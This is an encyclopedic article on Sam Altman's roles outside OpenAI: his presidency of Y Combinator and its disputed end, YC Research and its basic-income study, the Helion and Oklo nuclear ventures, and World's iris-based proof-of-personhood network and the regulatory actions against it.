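# Sam Altman's posts outside OpenAI: Y Combinator, World, Helion, Oklo and Merge Labs

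## Y Combinator and YC Research, 2011 to 2019

Sam Altman (born 1985) is an American entrepreneur and investor, best known as the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI says it aims to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman has held other posts for most of his career. He ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator for five years, chaired two nuclear power companies, Helion and Oklo, and co-founded World, an identity and cryptocurrency network, and Merge Labs, which works on linking brains to computers. He also owns shares in several hundred other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI.

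Altman left Stanford University in 2005 after two years and co-founded Loopt, a phone app that showed people where their friends were. Loopt was in the first batch of companies that Y Combinator (YC) funded. It raised more than $30 million but never found a large audience, and the payments company Green Dot bought it for $43.4 million in March 2012. Altman had joined YC as a part-time partner in 2011. He became its president in 2014, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 while still in that job, and left YC in 2019 to run OpenAI full time.

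A startup accelerator accepts new companies in batches, gives each one a little money and a few months of advice, and takes a small share of each in return. YC's program ends with Demo Day, when the founders present their companies to investors. By 2019 YC was investing $150,000 for 7% of each company. Most startups never become worth much, so the business depends on owning part of the few that become very large, such as Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe, which all went through YC.

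### What Altman changed

Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, founded YC in 2005 with Jessica Livingston, now his wife, and two others. In *Sam Altman for President*, Graham (2014) said he was handing YC over to Altman because he was not the best person to grow it. He argued that starting a company was becoming a normal thing to do, so YC would have to grow in proportion. He called Altman "fearsomely effective" and "fundamentally benevolent", and said recruiting him had taken more than a year.

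Altman wanted YC to fund 1,000 new companies a year. He also wanted it to fund more "hard technology" companies, which have to solve a scientific or engineering problem before they have anything to sell. Helion and Oklo both went through the programme. Ankeny's *Meet Y Combinator's Bold Whiz Kid Boss*, written after Altman's first year, described YC as making bigger and bolder bets across a wider range of startups.

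In July 2015 Y Combinator started the YC Fellowship, which gave small grants to companies too young for the main programme. In October 2015 it started the YC Continuity Fund, which invested in YC companies long after Demo Day. The fund planned to make a "pro rata" investment (enough to keep YC's percentage from shrinking) in every round that valued a company below $300 million, according to Y Combinator's *YC Continuity*. In January 2016 Altman put a separate head in charge of each of YC's units. "YC was far too big for any person to run all of it," he told VentureBeat (2016). He continued to oversee the three investment programmes, and Y Combinator announced that he would run the new research lab himself until he found someone to do it full time.

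That September, Altman's title changed from president of YC to president of "YC Group". Michael Seibel took over the accelerator itself, and Altman took responsibility for starting new units, as Altman (2016) explained in *YC Changes*. Startup School, a free online course, replaced the Fellowship. Sataua (2026), in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*, reports a management lesson Altman has since drawn from these years, that powerful leaders can govern but cannot rule.

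YC grew under Altman but fell well short of the 1,000 companies a year he had wanted. Y Combinator (2019) counted 1,900 companies in its network by March 2019, with a combined market value of about $150 billion. More than 12,000 startups had applied for the winter 2019 batch and YC took over 200, a quarter more than the summer before. Two batches of that size come to a little over 400 companies a year. Startup School reached far more companies, with 10,500 taking part in 2018, and 30% of the winter 2019 batch had come through it. YC kept expanding after Altman left, reaching 414 companies in one batch, and then cut the next to 250. Geoff Ralston, his successor, said in 2026 that the cut was partly due to partners' worries about giving each startup enough attention.

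### YC Research

In October 2015 Altman announced a nonprofit lab alongside the accelerator. In *YC Research*, Altman (2015) argued that startups are poorly suited to work with a very long horizon, very open-ended questions, and technology that no single company should own. Investors, in his comparison, will pay for a more efficient piston engine but not for the open-ended research behind a jet engine. He gave $10 million of his own money to start the lab and planned to raise more for particular groups. Researchers would decide when to release their work, subject to some process for technology that could be dangerous, and their pay would not depend on how many papers they published. He said it would be perfectly acceptable for a project to take 25 years.

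Altman already had one such technology in mind, AI. In June 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reported remarks he had made on stage at an Airbnb conference. He said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. His half-joking tone makes the first remark poor evidence of what he expected, but he was both worried about AI and interested in it commercially six months before OpenAI existed.

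OpenAI became the lab's first project. It launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, and VentureBeat later named YC Research among the backers, along with Altman, Livingston, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman. OpenAI said in 2019 that it had collected $130 million, and TechCrunch reported that YC Research had contributed none of what it pledged. In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Altman, who was running YC, offered YC stock when he recruited the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei to OpenAI, which he had co-founded.

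By September 2016 the lab supported three more groups. One studied how to build new cities. Another, the Human Advancement Research Community, worked on programming languages and on software for modelling and teaching. The computing pioneer Alan Kay helped set its direction, and Altman thanked the software companies Infosys and SAP for supporting it. It closed in 2017. The third group studied basic income, a regular cash payment that people can spend as they like and don't have to work for. Altman expected technology to keep eliminating traditional jobs and thought some form of national basic income would eventually follow.

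Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the study's findings on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). They randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month as a comparison group. People who received the larger payment worked between one and two hours a week less than the comparison group, and spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. The researchers found no sign that recipients used the money to move into better jobs. Because the payments were randomly assigned, the study is strong evidence about the effects of a temporary payment to a small number of people in an ordinary labour market. Altman was interested in a lasting payment to everybody in an economy where machines have taken over much of the work, and the study is much weaker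 evidence about that.

YC Research formally separated from Y Combinator in June 2020 and became OpenResearch. YC wrote in an update to Altman's original post that the projects had operated independently for several years.

### Hydrazine Capital and the partners' own investments

YC's partners had always been free to invest their own money in the startups they advised. This is a clear conflict of interest, a situation in which someone who makes a decision for an organisation stands to gain personally from it. Having a conflict of interest is not itself misconduct, and a person who has one can still decide honestly. Organisations manage these conflicts through disclosure, rules about who may invest and when, and recusal, in which the person with the conflict takes no part in the decision.

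Partners' personal investments first caused trouble at YC by influencing outside investors. Partners saw the startups from the inside for months, so outside investors began to treat a partner's investment as a sign that a company was promising and the lack of one as a reason for doubt. Graham (2014), in *New YC Partner Investment Policy*, acknowledged that this was making it harder for startups without partner investment to raise money. The partners were therefore hurting companies that YC partly owned. A few weeks before he named Altman as president, Graham barred partners from investing in the first $500,000 a company raised until three weeks after Demo Day.

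Altman found that this was not enough, because partners were still investing during the batch. *YC Investment Policy and Email List* (Altman, 2014) tightened the rule that September. Partners now had to wait until some time after Demo Day or invest as part of a Series A, usually a startup's first large funding round. They could still rescue a good company that was about to run out of money, and any other exception needed case-by-case approval from partners with no stake in it. Altman also reported that YC had ended its special relationships with venture capital firms such as Sequoia. Those relationships had upset rival investors. He wrote that these changes should take care of every investing issue YC then knew about.

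Altman had more at stake in such rules than most. In April 2012, while he was a part-time partner, he and his brother Jack founded a venture fund, Hydrazine Capital, with $21 million. Altman put in a large part of the $5 million he had made from Loopt, but most of the money came from Thiel, the investor who was his main backer in Silicon Valley. Altman invested three quarters of the fund in YC companies, and he was still running it when he became YC's president in 2014.

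Altman also bought into Stripe and Airbnb. He invested in Reddit, another company from YC's first batch, in 2014, 2015 and 2021. He ran Reddit for eight days in 2014, between two chief executives, and held about 9% of it before it went public in 2024. By June 2024 he had stakes in more than 400 companies, worth around $2.8 billion. Not all of that wealth came from his job at YC, but the job gave him an early look at several thousand founders and gave them a reason to want him as a shareholder.

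Farrow and Marantz report that by 2018 several partners had complained to Graham that Altman was using his position to get priority in investments. YC's 2014 rules left room for this, because they set how long a partner had to wait to invest but not who went first when a sought-after company had room for only one more investor. As president, Altman had an obvious advantage over his colleagues in such cases. No published record shows which deals the partners had in mind, so the charge is hard to test.

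### The departure

On March 8, 2019, YC announced that Altman was stepping down as president. According to the announcement, quoted in People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down*, he "is transitioning to Chairman of YC" and would have more time for OpenAI. Somerville (2019) reported for Reuters that day, in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, that he would remain as chairman. In May, Altman (2019) named Ralston as the new president and described his own future role as advisor.

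Altman never became chairman of YC. Farrow and Marantz, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), write that he told some partners he would give up the presidency and become chairman instead. YC later edited its post about the change to say that he had "stepped away from any formal position", and then removed that line too. Farrow and Marantz date the post to May 2019, but news reports show that the chairmanship was public in March. The surviving version of the March post gives YC's growth figures and does not mention Altman. As late as 2021, a filing with the US securities regulator still listed him as chairman of YC. Altman says he did not learn of this until much later.

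The reason Altman left YC is disputed. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated him, the Washington Post reported that YC had fired him too. Al-Sibai's *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* summarises the account of three people familiar with the matter, who said Graham flew from Britain to San Francisco to fire him in person. Farrow and Marantz write that after the partners complained in 2018, Graham and Livingston had a frank talk with Altman, who agreed to leave but then resisted in practice. They report that Graham has been clear in private that the reason was mistrust among the partners, and that he once told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." They rely on interviews with several YC founders and partners and on documents from the time, which they do not identify in that passage.

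Altman says that nobody fired him and that he did not resist. Graham also denies that Altman was removed. He wrote in 2024 that Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years. According to Graham, when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told Altman that YC should find someone else to run it if he meant to work at OpenAI full time. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote. He repeated the denial in April 2026, adding that he was not trying to defend Altman and was only tired of reading false accounts of his own actions.

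Graham gave the context for the remark about lying. He recalled that after Altman resigned, a partner told him that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. Graham replied that Altman had always said the partners were happy, so Altman was either out of touch or lying. Graham added that every YC president says the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor was wrong about it too.

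In both accounts, partners were unhappy and the founders put a demand to Altman that led to his departure. The accounts differ on the order of events. If Graham learned of the discontent only after the resignation, it cannot have been his reason for pressing Altman to go. If partners came to him in 2018, his account leaves out the most important thing he knew. The dates in his account don't quite fit either, since OpenAI published its plan for the subsidiary on March 11, 2019, three days after YC's announcement, though he may well mean that OpenAI's leaders had told him earlier in private. Graham also told the New Yorker, "We didn't have the legal power to fire anyone", and that he and Livingston could only apply moral pressure. That is consistent with his denial that Altman was fired, but also with Altman being forced out in practice without being legally fired. The evidence favours a departure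 under pressure in which the partners' discontent played some part. Only the reporters and the participants have seen the documents that would show how large that part was.

Graham has a financial interest in the matter too. Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, reports that YC owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, which would be worth just over $5 billion at the company's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Gruber argues that journalists who quote Graham on Altman's character ought to mention this stake. He also observes that Graham has denied removing Altman but has never explicitly said that Altman is honest. The 0.6% figure comes from one unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors. Gruber also concludes that Graham personally has billions at stake, but the figure covers YC as a whole, and that conclusion would require knowing how much of YC Graham still owns.

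## Helion and Oklo: fusion and fission power

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". Chips now account for most of the cost of a data centre. Altman imagines robots that can run the whole supply chain, from mining to chip factories, and build more robots and data centres. Manufacturing costs would then fall, leaving electricity as the main cost of AI.

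He had made the same prediction to a US Senate committee a month earlier. Luccioni (2025), in *AI Doesn't Need More Energy*, quotes him as saying that the abundance of AI "will be limited by the abundance of energy". His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), adds that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year and that lower prices lead to much more use, so total demand for power keeps growing. He also told Senator John Curtis that quality of life rises whenever energy gets cheaper, and that in the short term the extra supply would probably be natural gas (Curtis, *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*).

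The prediction depends on automated construction. *The Gentle Singularity* puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand queries costs about 3 cents. If chips stay scarce, electricity could remain a small part of the cost of AI for a long time. Luccioni rejects the priority on energy, arguing that AI needs less concentration of power rather than more energy. Even if Altman is right, his argument supports any cheap source of electricity, not fusion or small reactors in particular.

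Altman first invested in Helion, a fusion company in Everett, Washington, before OpenAI launched in December 2015, so OpenAI can't be the original reason for his nuclear investments. Sources differ on whether he first invested in 2014 or 2015. He became Helion's chairman in 2015 and also chaired Oklo, another Y Combinator company, which designs small fission reactors.

### How Helion's machine is meant to work

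Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius before enough of them collide hard enough to merge. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. Most fusion projects try to hold a plasma steady for a long time and use its heat to make steam for a turbine. Helion aims to produce fusion in short pulses and generate electricity without steam.

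Helion's *FAQ & technical resources* divides each pulse into five steps:

1. Magnets at the two ends of a long tube form the fuel into two rings of plasma. Each ring carries an electric current, and the magnetic field of that current helps hold the ring together, rather like a smoke ring. Physicists call this shape a field-reversed configuration (FRC).
2. More magnets fire the rings at each other at about 1.6 million kilometres per hour, and they merge in the middle.
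3. A stronger magnetic field squeezes the merged plasma until it is hot and dense enough for fusion.
4. Nuclei fuse and give off fast charged particles. These heat the plasma further, and it expands.
5. The expanding plasma pushes back against the magnetic field. A changing magnetic field drives a current through any coil around it (Faraday's law), so the push sends electricity back to the capacitors that powered the magnets.

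The pulse lasts less than a millisecond. In *More on Helion's pulsed approach to fusion* (2025), David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, compares the cycle to a piston engine, with fusion in place of burning fuel and a magnetic field in place of the piston.

The case for the design rests mostly on its energy balance. Suppose the capacitors put energy E into a pulse and the machine would recover a fraction η of it without any fusion. The pulse produces net electricity if the electricity captured from fusion exceeds (1 − η)E. Helion's current prototype stores about 50 megajoules. If it recovered 95% of that, it would need to capture 2.5 megajoules from fusion to break even. At 90% recovery it would need 5 megajoules, so a drop of five percentage points would double the requirement.

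This is why Helion says it does not need ignition, the point at which fusion heats the plasma enough to make up for all its losses. In *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* (2025), Kirtley argues that a machine with high enough energy recovery could produce surplus electricity even when fusion releases less energy than went into heating the fuel. But a power plant has to do much better than break even. A plant delivering 50 megawatts at one pulse per second would need a surplus of 50 megajoules from each pulse. At ten pulses per second, the surplus could be 5 megajoules, but the switches and magnets would wear out sooner.

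Helion's choice of fuel follows from the same design. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, but neutrons carry away most of the energy it releases. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they pass through the magnetic field without pushing on it. A mixture of deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium, releases most of its energy in charged particles, which push on the field. But this fuel needs higher temperatures, and helium-3 is very rare on Earth.

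Helion plans to make its own helium-3 by fusing deuterium with deuterium. About half of those reactions produce helium-3 directly, and the other half produce tritium, which decays into helium-3 with a half-life of 12.3 years. Much of the supply would therefore arrive years after the reaction. Deuterium reactions also give off neutrons, so the plant would still need heavy shielding.

### What Polaris has shown

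Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype, is 19 metres long. In February 2026 Helion (2026) announced that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees and produced measurable fusion from deuterium and tritium, both firsts for a privately funded machine. Helion ultimately wants to use deuterium and helium-3, which are harder to fuse. Its *Frequently asked questions*, updated in May 2026, gives a range of 200 to 600 million degrees for that fuel.

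By May 2026 Helion had not shown that fusion could add electricity to the capacitors. The same page lists this first among the remaining risks, ahead of faster pulsing, materials that can survive the conditions, and longer confinement of the plasma. Helion says it has measured efficient recovery of magnetic energy in its prototypes. That measurement doesn't show how much electricity fusion would add, and recovery of more than 95% from a plasma in which fusion is taking place is still a projection.

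Helion has missed several of its own target dates. In 2015 Kirtley predicted "scientific net energy gain", meaning more energy out of the fusion reaction than it takes to drive it, within three years. Popular Science's *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028* reports that in 2023 a representative would not say whether Helion had achieved this, but said the forecast had assumed faster fundraising. In 2021 the company said Polaris would demonstrate net electricity, producing more than it consumes, as soon as 2024, but it did not finish building the machine until late that year.

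Helion has since dropped that goal. It now says Polaris will "demonstrate electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy end up as electricity in the capacitors. Helion explains the change by saying the industry had never defined "net electricity" well. Whether a machine produces net electricity does depend on which parts of it one counts, but Helion could have chosen a definition and kept the target. The new goal is much easier to meet, as Neuhauser (2026) points out in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*.

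In May 2026 Helion was also building Tiny Merge, a testbed less than one-eighth the size of Polaris, to study how the plasma rings form and merge. Results from earlier prototypes had raised new questions about those steps, according to GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed*. A small machine is a sensible way to answer them quickly, but these are the first two steps of the cycle, and Helion was already constructing the building for its commercial plant.

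### The physicists' doubts

The most severe critic is John Slough, a Helion co-founder who has since split with the company. He worked on FRCs for decades, hired Kirtley around 2008, and did much of the research behind the idea of colliding two plasma rings. He told Scientific American in *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* that firing the rings together so fast and then compressing them causes violent instabilities, which destroy the plasma's magnetic field before enough fusion can happen. He also considers deuterium and helium-3 fuel physically implausible in this design. Kirtley replies that Slough uses dated one-dimensional models and that many instabilities don't have time to grow during such a short pulse.

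Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and colleagues make a different objection, to a 2023 paper by Kirtley and Richard Milroy, also of Helion. The paper's projected energy gains rely on the nuclei staying much hotter than the electrons around them. Only the nuclei fuse, but the magnets also have to contain the pressure of the hot electrons, which radiate energy away. Lackner's group calculated that ordinary collisions move heat to the electrons quickly enough to make the requirements "much more demanding" than the paper suggests. Helion answers that the nuclei need to stay hotter only until the pulse has produced its fusion and returned its energy.

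A shorter pulse loses less heat to the electrons but also produces less fusion, because at a given temperature both amounts per nucleus depend on the plasma's density multiplied by how long it lasts. A denser plasma speeds up both. Helion can accept a small amount of fusion per pulse only if it recovers nearly all of the energy it put in, so its reply to Lackner depends on the unproven recovery figure.

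Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, concluded in another 2026 paper that a machine like Polaris would probably not make enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he described himself as on the pessimistic side about every fusion company. Helion says modern equipment can recover energy far more efficiently than older experiments suggest.

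Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is less dismissive. He told Scientific American that direct recovery would be a real advantage if it works, because the machine would need less fusion, but he complained that Helion publishes too little for outsiders to judge. The company says it values peer review but keeps some data proprietary. Its engineers measure the charge on the capacitors before and after every pulse, so they already have the instruments for the decisive test. Until Helion publishes a result from that test, the critics have the stronger case, though they have not proved that the machine can't make useful power.

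### Orion and the contract with Microsoft

In May 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a fusion plant that Helion had not yet built. It was the first power purchase agreement for fusion. MIT Technology Review's *Startup says its first fusion plant five years away* reported that the plant was to start in 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts within a year. If Helion misses the deadline, it must pay penalties to Microsoft and to Constellation, the energy company that handles the sale of the power.

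In July 2025, Helion started work on the site of the plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington. Helion (2025) said it was on track to provide Microsoft with energy by 2028. On its website, the company now promises only that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", and does not define that phrase. At a conference in the summer of 2026, Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, ruled out full power in 2028. She said the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and to begin operations by the end of that year.

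The original promise allowed a year to build up to full power, so reaching it in 2029 would still meet that promise, but reaching it in 2030 would not. The more important change is that Helion could perhaps begin "operations" in 2028 without supplying any electricity. Whether that would satisfy Microsoft depends on contract terms that neither company has made public.

In June 2026 the Washington Department of Health gave Orion licences for radioactive materials and radioactive air emissions. Helion (2026) described itself as the first company in the world with the regulatory licences needed for a fusion power plant. The United States regulates fusion machines much like particle accelerators, not like fission reactors, because fusion machines cannot have a runaway chain reaction and hold very little fuel. The licences show that the state considers Helion able to handle the radiation safely,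 not that Orion will produce power.

Investors have been more confident in Helion than the physicists have. Altman put $375 million into the company in 2021, according to *Microsoft agrees to buy power from a Sam Altman–backed nuclear fusion startup* (Gordon, 2023). That November he led a $500 million round, in which investors promised another $1.7 billion if Helion met certain milestones. In January 2025 the company was worth $5.4 billion. In June 2026 it raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy* (Proctor, 2026). *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reported another $35 million in September. Part of the money will pay for Orion and a capacitor factory in Everett.

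In October 2026 the US Department of Commerce signed a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million to make the high-voltage semiconductors its power systems need, alongside $50 million of private investment. The government had not yet awarded the money. The subsidy is for manufacturing parts, so it is not an official judgment that Helion's fusion machine will work.

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, as OpenAI and Helion explored a possible partnership. Some pages published later that year still incorrectly list him as chairman.

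### Oklo's reactor

Oklo, founded in 2013 by the nuclear engineers Jacob DeWitte and Caroline Cochran, works with fission, a much better understood process that splits heavy nuclei such as uranium. Each split releases neutrons, which go on to split more nuclei. Most power reactors use water to carry away the heat and to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. Oklo's design, Aurora, is a fast reactor. It leaves the neutrons at high speed and uses liquid sodium for cooling.

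Sodium barely slows neutrons, and it stays liquid at high temperatures without the thick pressure vessel that a water-cooled reactor needs. Fast neutrons can also split some of the heavy elements that build up in used nuclear fuel, which Oklo hopes to recycle. However, sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. A small fast reactor also needs uranium with more uranium-235 than ordinary plants use, and few suppliers make it. For the first Aurora, the Department of Energy set aside about five tonnes of material recovered from the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, an old government reactor in Idaho.

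That reactor ran on the same principles from 1964 to 1994, so there is little doubt that Aurora could work. Oklo has to show that it can get a licence, find enough fuel, and build reactors cheaply.

In March 2020 Oklo applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, to build and run a 1.5-megawatt Aurora reactor in Idaho. The NRC denied the application in January 2022, saying that Oklo had left significant gaps in its description of possible accidents and in its classification of safety equipment, which determines which parts must meet the strictest standards. The NRC did not find the reactor unsafe, and it left Oklo free to apply again. Oklo has since enlarged the design to as much as 75 megawatts, so it would have needed a largely new safety case even if the NRC had approved the first application.

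Altman took Oklo public through a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money first and then looks for a private company to merge with. He and the financier Michael Klein had set up the SPAC, AltC Acquisition Corp., which raised $500 million in July 2021. In July 2023 AltC agreed to merge with Oklo in a deal that valued the reactor company at $850 million. Altman was on both sides of the deal, as AltC's chief executive and Oklo's chairman. Some AltC shareholders used their right to take their money back before the merger closed in May 2024, and Oklo received about $306 million before expenses. Its shares lost more than half their value on the first day of trading under its own name, but later recovered. In October 2025 the company was worth over $20 billion, although it had not yet sold any electricity.

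Altman stepped down as Oklo's chairman in April 2025, and DeWitte took over. The stated reason was to free Oklo to pursue partnerships with AI companies, possibly including OpenAI.

Oklo broke ground for the first Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory in September 2025. By then the Department of Energy had chosen the project for a programme in which it authorises test reactors itself. This gave Oklo a way to start its first reactor without waiting for the NRC, although it planned to seek an NRC licence later for commercial operation. Oklo was then aiming for late 2027 or early 2028.

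Oklo has a long list of customers, but many of their agreements are not firm orders. The largest is a non-binding plan from December 2024 to supply the data centre company Switch with up to 12 gigawatts by 2044, which would take 160 reactors of 75 megawatts each. Equinix, another data centre company, paid $25 million in advance towards up to 500 megawatts. In January 2026 Meta agreed to help fund a group of Oklo reactors in Pike County, Ohio, by paying for some of the power in advance. Oklo planned to start the first as early as 2030 and reach 1.2 gigawatts by 2034. The advance payments help fund early work and are some evidence of demand, but the Idaho reactor will be the first real test of what Oklo's electricity costs.

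## World and Merge Labs: proving who is human, and linking brains to computers

World, Altman's identity network, is based on two predictions. The first is that capable AI will make it hard to tell people from bots online, and the second is that AI will create enormous wealth, which most people may not share in. Altman founded Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, in 2019 with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. Altman is its chairman, and Blania, who had been doing research at Caltech, is its chief executive. The network was called Worldcoin until 2024.

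The founders' answer to the first problem is proof of personhood, a way to show online that an account belongs to a real and unique human without revealing which one. Uniqueness matters as much as being human because one person with a thousand accounts can buy up concert tickets or swing an online vote, and AI makes that many accounts easy to run. Vitalik Buterin (2023), who co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain that World builds on, summed up the plan in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* as a good proof-of-personhood system plus a basic income for everyone. The basic income needs proof of personhood because paying everyone the same amount requires a way to stop people from claiming twice.

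### Altman's plan for sharing the wealth

Altman explained the second idea in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The title refers to the long-running trend of computer chips providing the same computing power for less money. Altman argued that AI would make most goods cheaper in the same way, because labour is the main cost at many stages of making them. But he also argued that cheap machine labour would shift power from workers to the owners of companies and land, leaving many people worse off unless governments changed how they tax.

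Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay it 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute both to every citizen over 18. Altman assumed that American companies and private land, together worth about $80 trillion, would double in value within ten years, and that the tax would then reduce that value by 15%. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 a year for each of 250 million adults. Because companies would pay in shares, a company's original shareholders would own about 78% of it after ten years.

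World can't do any of this, because it has no power to tax. It gives new users a cryptocurrency token, WLD, which is worth only what other people will pay for it and carries no claim on the profits of AI companies. In July 2023 a new user in Kenya received 26 tokens worth $59, according to Quartz. In its launch letter, Worldcoin (2023) promised only to "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI" (universal basic income). World could at most help distribute an income that somebody else funded.

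Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes OpenAI's April 2026 proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund", which AI companies would start with donated shares. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make the contribution compulsory. Neither plan relies on World to identify the recipients.

### From an iris to a World ID

A new user has to visit an Orb, a camera device about the size of a football. The Orb photographs the user's face and eyes and checks that the user is a living person. This check runs on the Orb, so nobody has to upload the images, according to a copy of the project's white paper in World DAO's *World ID*.

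Software then turns the texture of the iris into a 12,800-digit iris code, as Annett, Keagle and Giordano note in *The Orb's Eye*. World compares the new code with the codes of everyone who has already signed up. Two photographs of the same eye are never quite identical, so the system counts how many digits differ and treats a small enough difference as a match.

This comparison is the reason for using irises. The system compares each new user with everyone in the database, so the chance of a false match grows with every person who joins. To wrongly reject no more than one newcomer in a hundred, a system with 18 million users can make only one false match in about 1.8 billion comparisons. With a billion users, the limit would be one in 100 billion. Tools for Humanity says faces and fingerprints don't vary enough between people for this level of accuracy. However, Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb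 Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that alcohol and eye disorders may cause iris scans to fail.

If the code is new, the user gets a World ID, which Freethink's *How proof-of-human tech could save the internet* compares to a digital passport stored on the phone. When the user presents the ID to a website, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website learns that the user holds one of the IDs on World's list, but not which one. According to World DAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, World first used these proofs to hand out its own tokens, because it needed to know whether someone had already claimed them but not who the person was.

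### What World stores

World says the Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the user's phone and then deletes its own copy. In 2023 users could choose to let the company keep the images. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* pointed out that either way, users had to trust the company to do as it said.

The system has to keep iris codes so that it can recognise when someone signs up a second time. The Worldcoin Foundation originally held all the codes in one database. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* (2023) that using the codes only to catch duplicates would expose users to few direct threats, but that using them to authorise payments would be "quite risky". He also worried that contractors could press people in poor communities to hand over optional personal data.

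TACEO's *MPC for iris code uniqueness* says that a large collection of real iris codes is a risk even without names attached. To deal with this risk, World adopted secure multi-party computation in May 2024, using technology supplied by TACEO. The method splits each code into pieces and gives them to different organisations. To split the number 7 three ways, for example, two organisations could each get a random number and the third could get whatever number brings the total to 7. No piece reveals anything by itself, but together the organisations can work out whether a new code matches an old one. World says it deleted the original codes after the move.

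Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that the system has no central database and that the company can't read the scans. However, a database of everyone's irises still exists, split among organisations, and it stays secret only as long as they don't combine their pieces. This is an improvement on a single database that one employee or hacker could copy.

### Sold and borrowed identities

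A World ID shows that a unique person once stood in front of an Orb, but not that the same person is using the ID now. Someone who needs money can sell or rent out their ID.

The best evidence on how this happens comes from another network, Idena, which also gave each verified person one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) traced its history from 2019 to a crisis in 2022. Idena succeeded in verifying humans, but "puppeteers" soon controlled many of the accounts by paying people to keep proving that they were unique and to hand over their secret keys. The network was meant to be made up of equals, but it became a set of hidden groups competing for rewards.

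World has a partial defence that Idena lacked. For sensitive uses, the phone's camera can compare the user's face with the record made at the Orb. A buyer can't pass that check, but can pay the seller to pass it each time, and Idena's participants did something very similar. A large payment to every ID holder would make World IDs more valuable to buyers, and so would attract puppeteers.

### Recruitment and the regulators

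World tested the Orb mostly in poorer countries, using contractors paid per sign-up. By March 2022 they had scanned about 450,000 people. That April, BuzzFeed News and MIT Technology Review published investigations within a day of each other. BuzzFeed News found that the company had stored nearly half a million iris scans and had set no date for deleting them. MIT Technology Review found that World's representatives had "used deceptive marketing practices", collected more personal data than the company admitted, and failed to get meaningful informed consent. Recruiters offered cash, AirPods and promises of future wealth, and in some cases paid local officials, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin's First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*. The reporters gathered accounts from several countries, which suggests that the problems went beyond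 a few rogue contractors.

Many regulators have since acted against World, and one of their main objections is to the payments. Under European-style privacy laws, consent is valid only if people give it freely, and someone who badly needs $50 may not be free to refuse it. Brazil's data protection authority barred the company in January 2025 from paying for iris scans. Kenya suspended sign-ups in August 2023, and police dropped a criminal investigation the following June. But in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy commission ordered the company to stop collecting data and found that offering money had made people's consent invalid. A month later Thailand told it to delete the data of 1.2 million people.

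European regulators have focused on children's data and on whether people can withdraw consent or have their data deleted. In March 2024 Spain ordered World to halt for three months, and a Madrid court refused to block the order. Portugal followed, citing poor information for users, data from minors, and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. Bavaria's data protection authority leads EU oversight of World because the company's European base is there. In December 2024 it ordered World to offer deletion that complies with EU law and to erase some data collected earlier without a sufficient legal basis.

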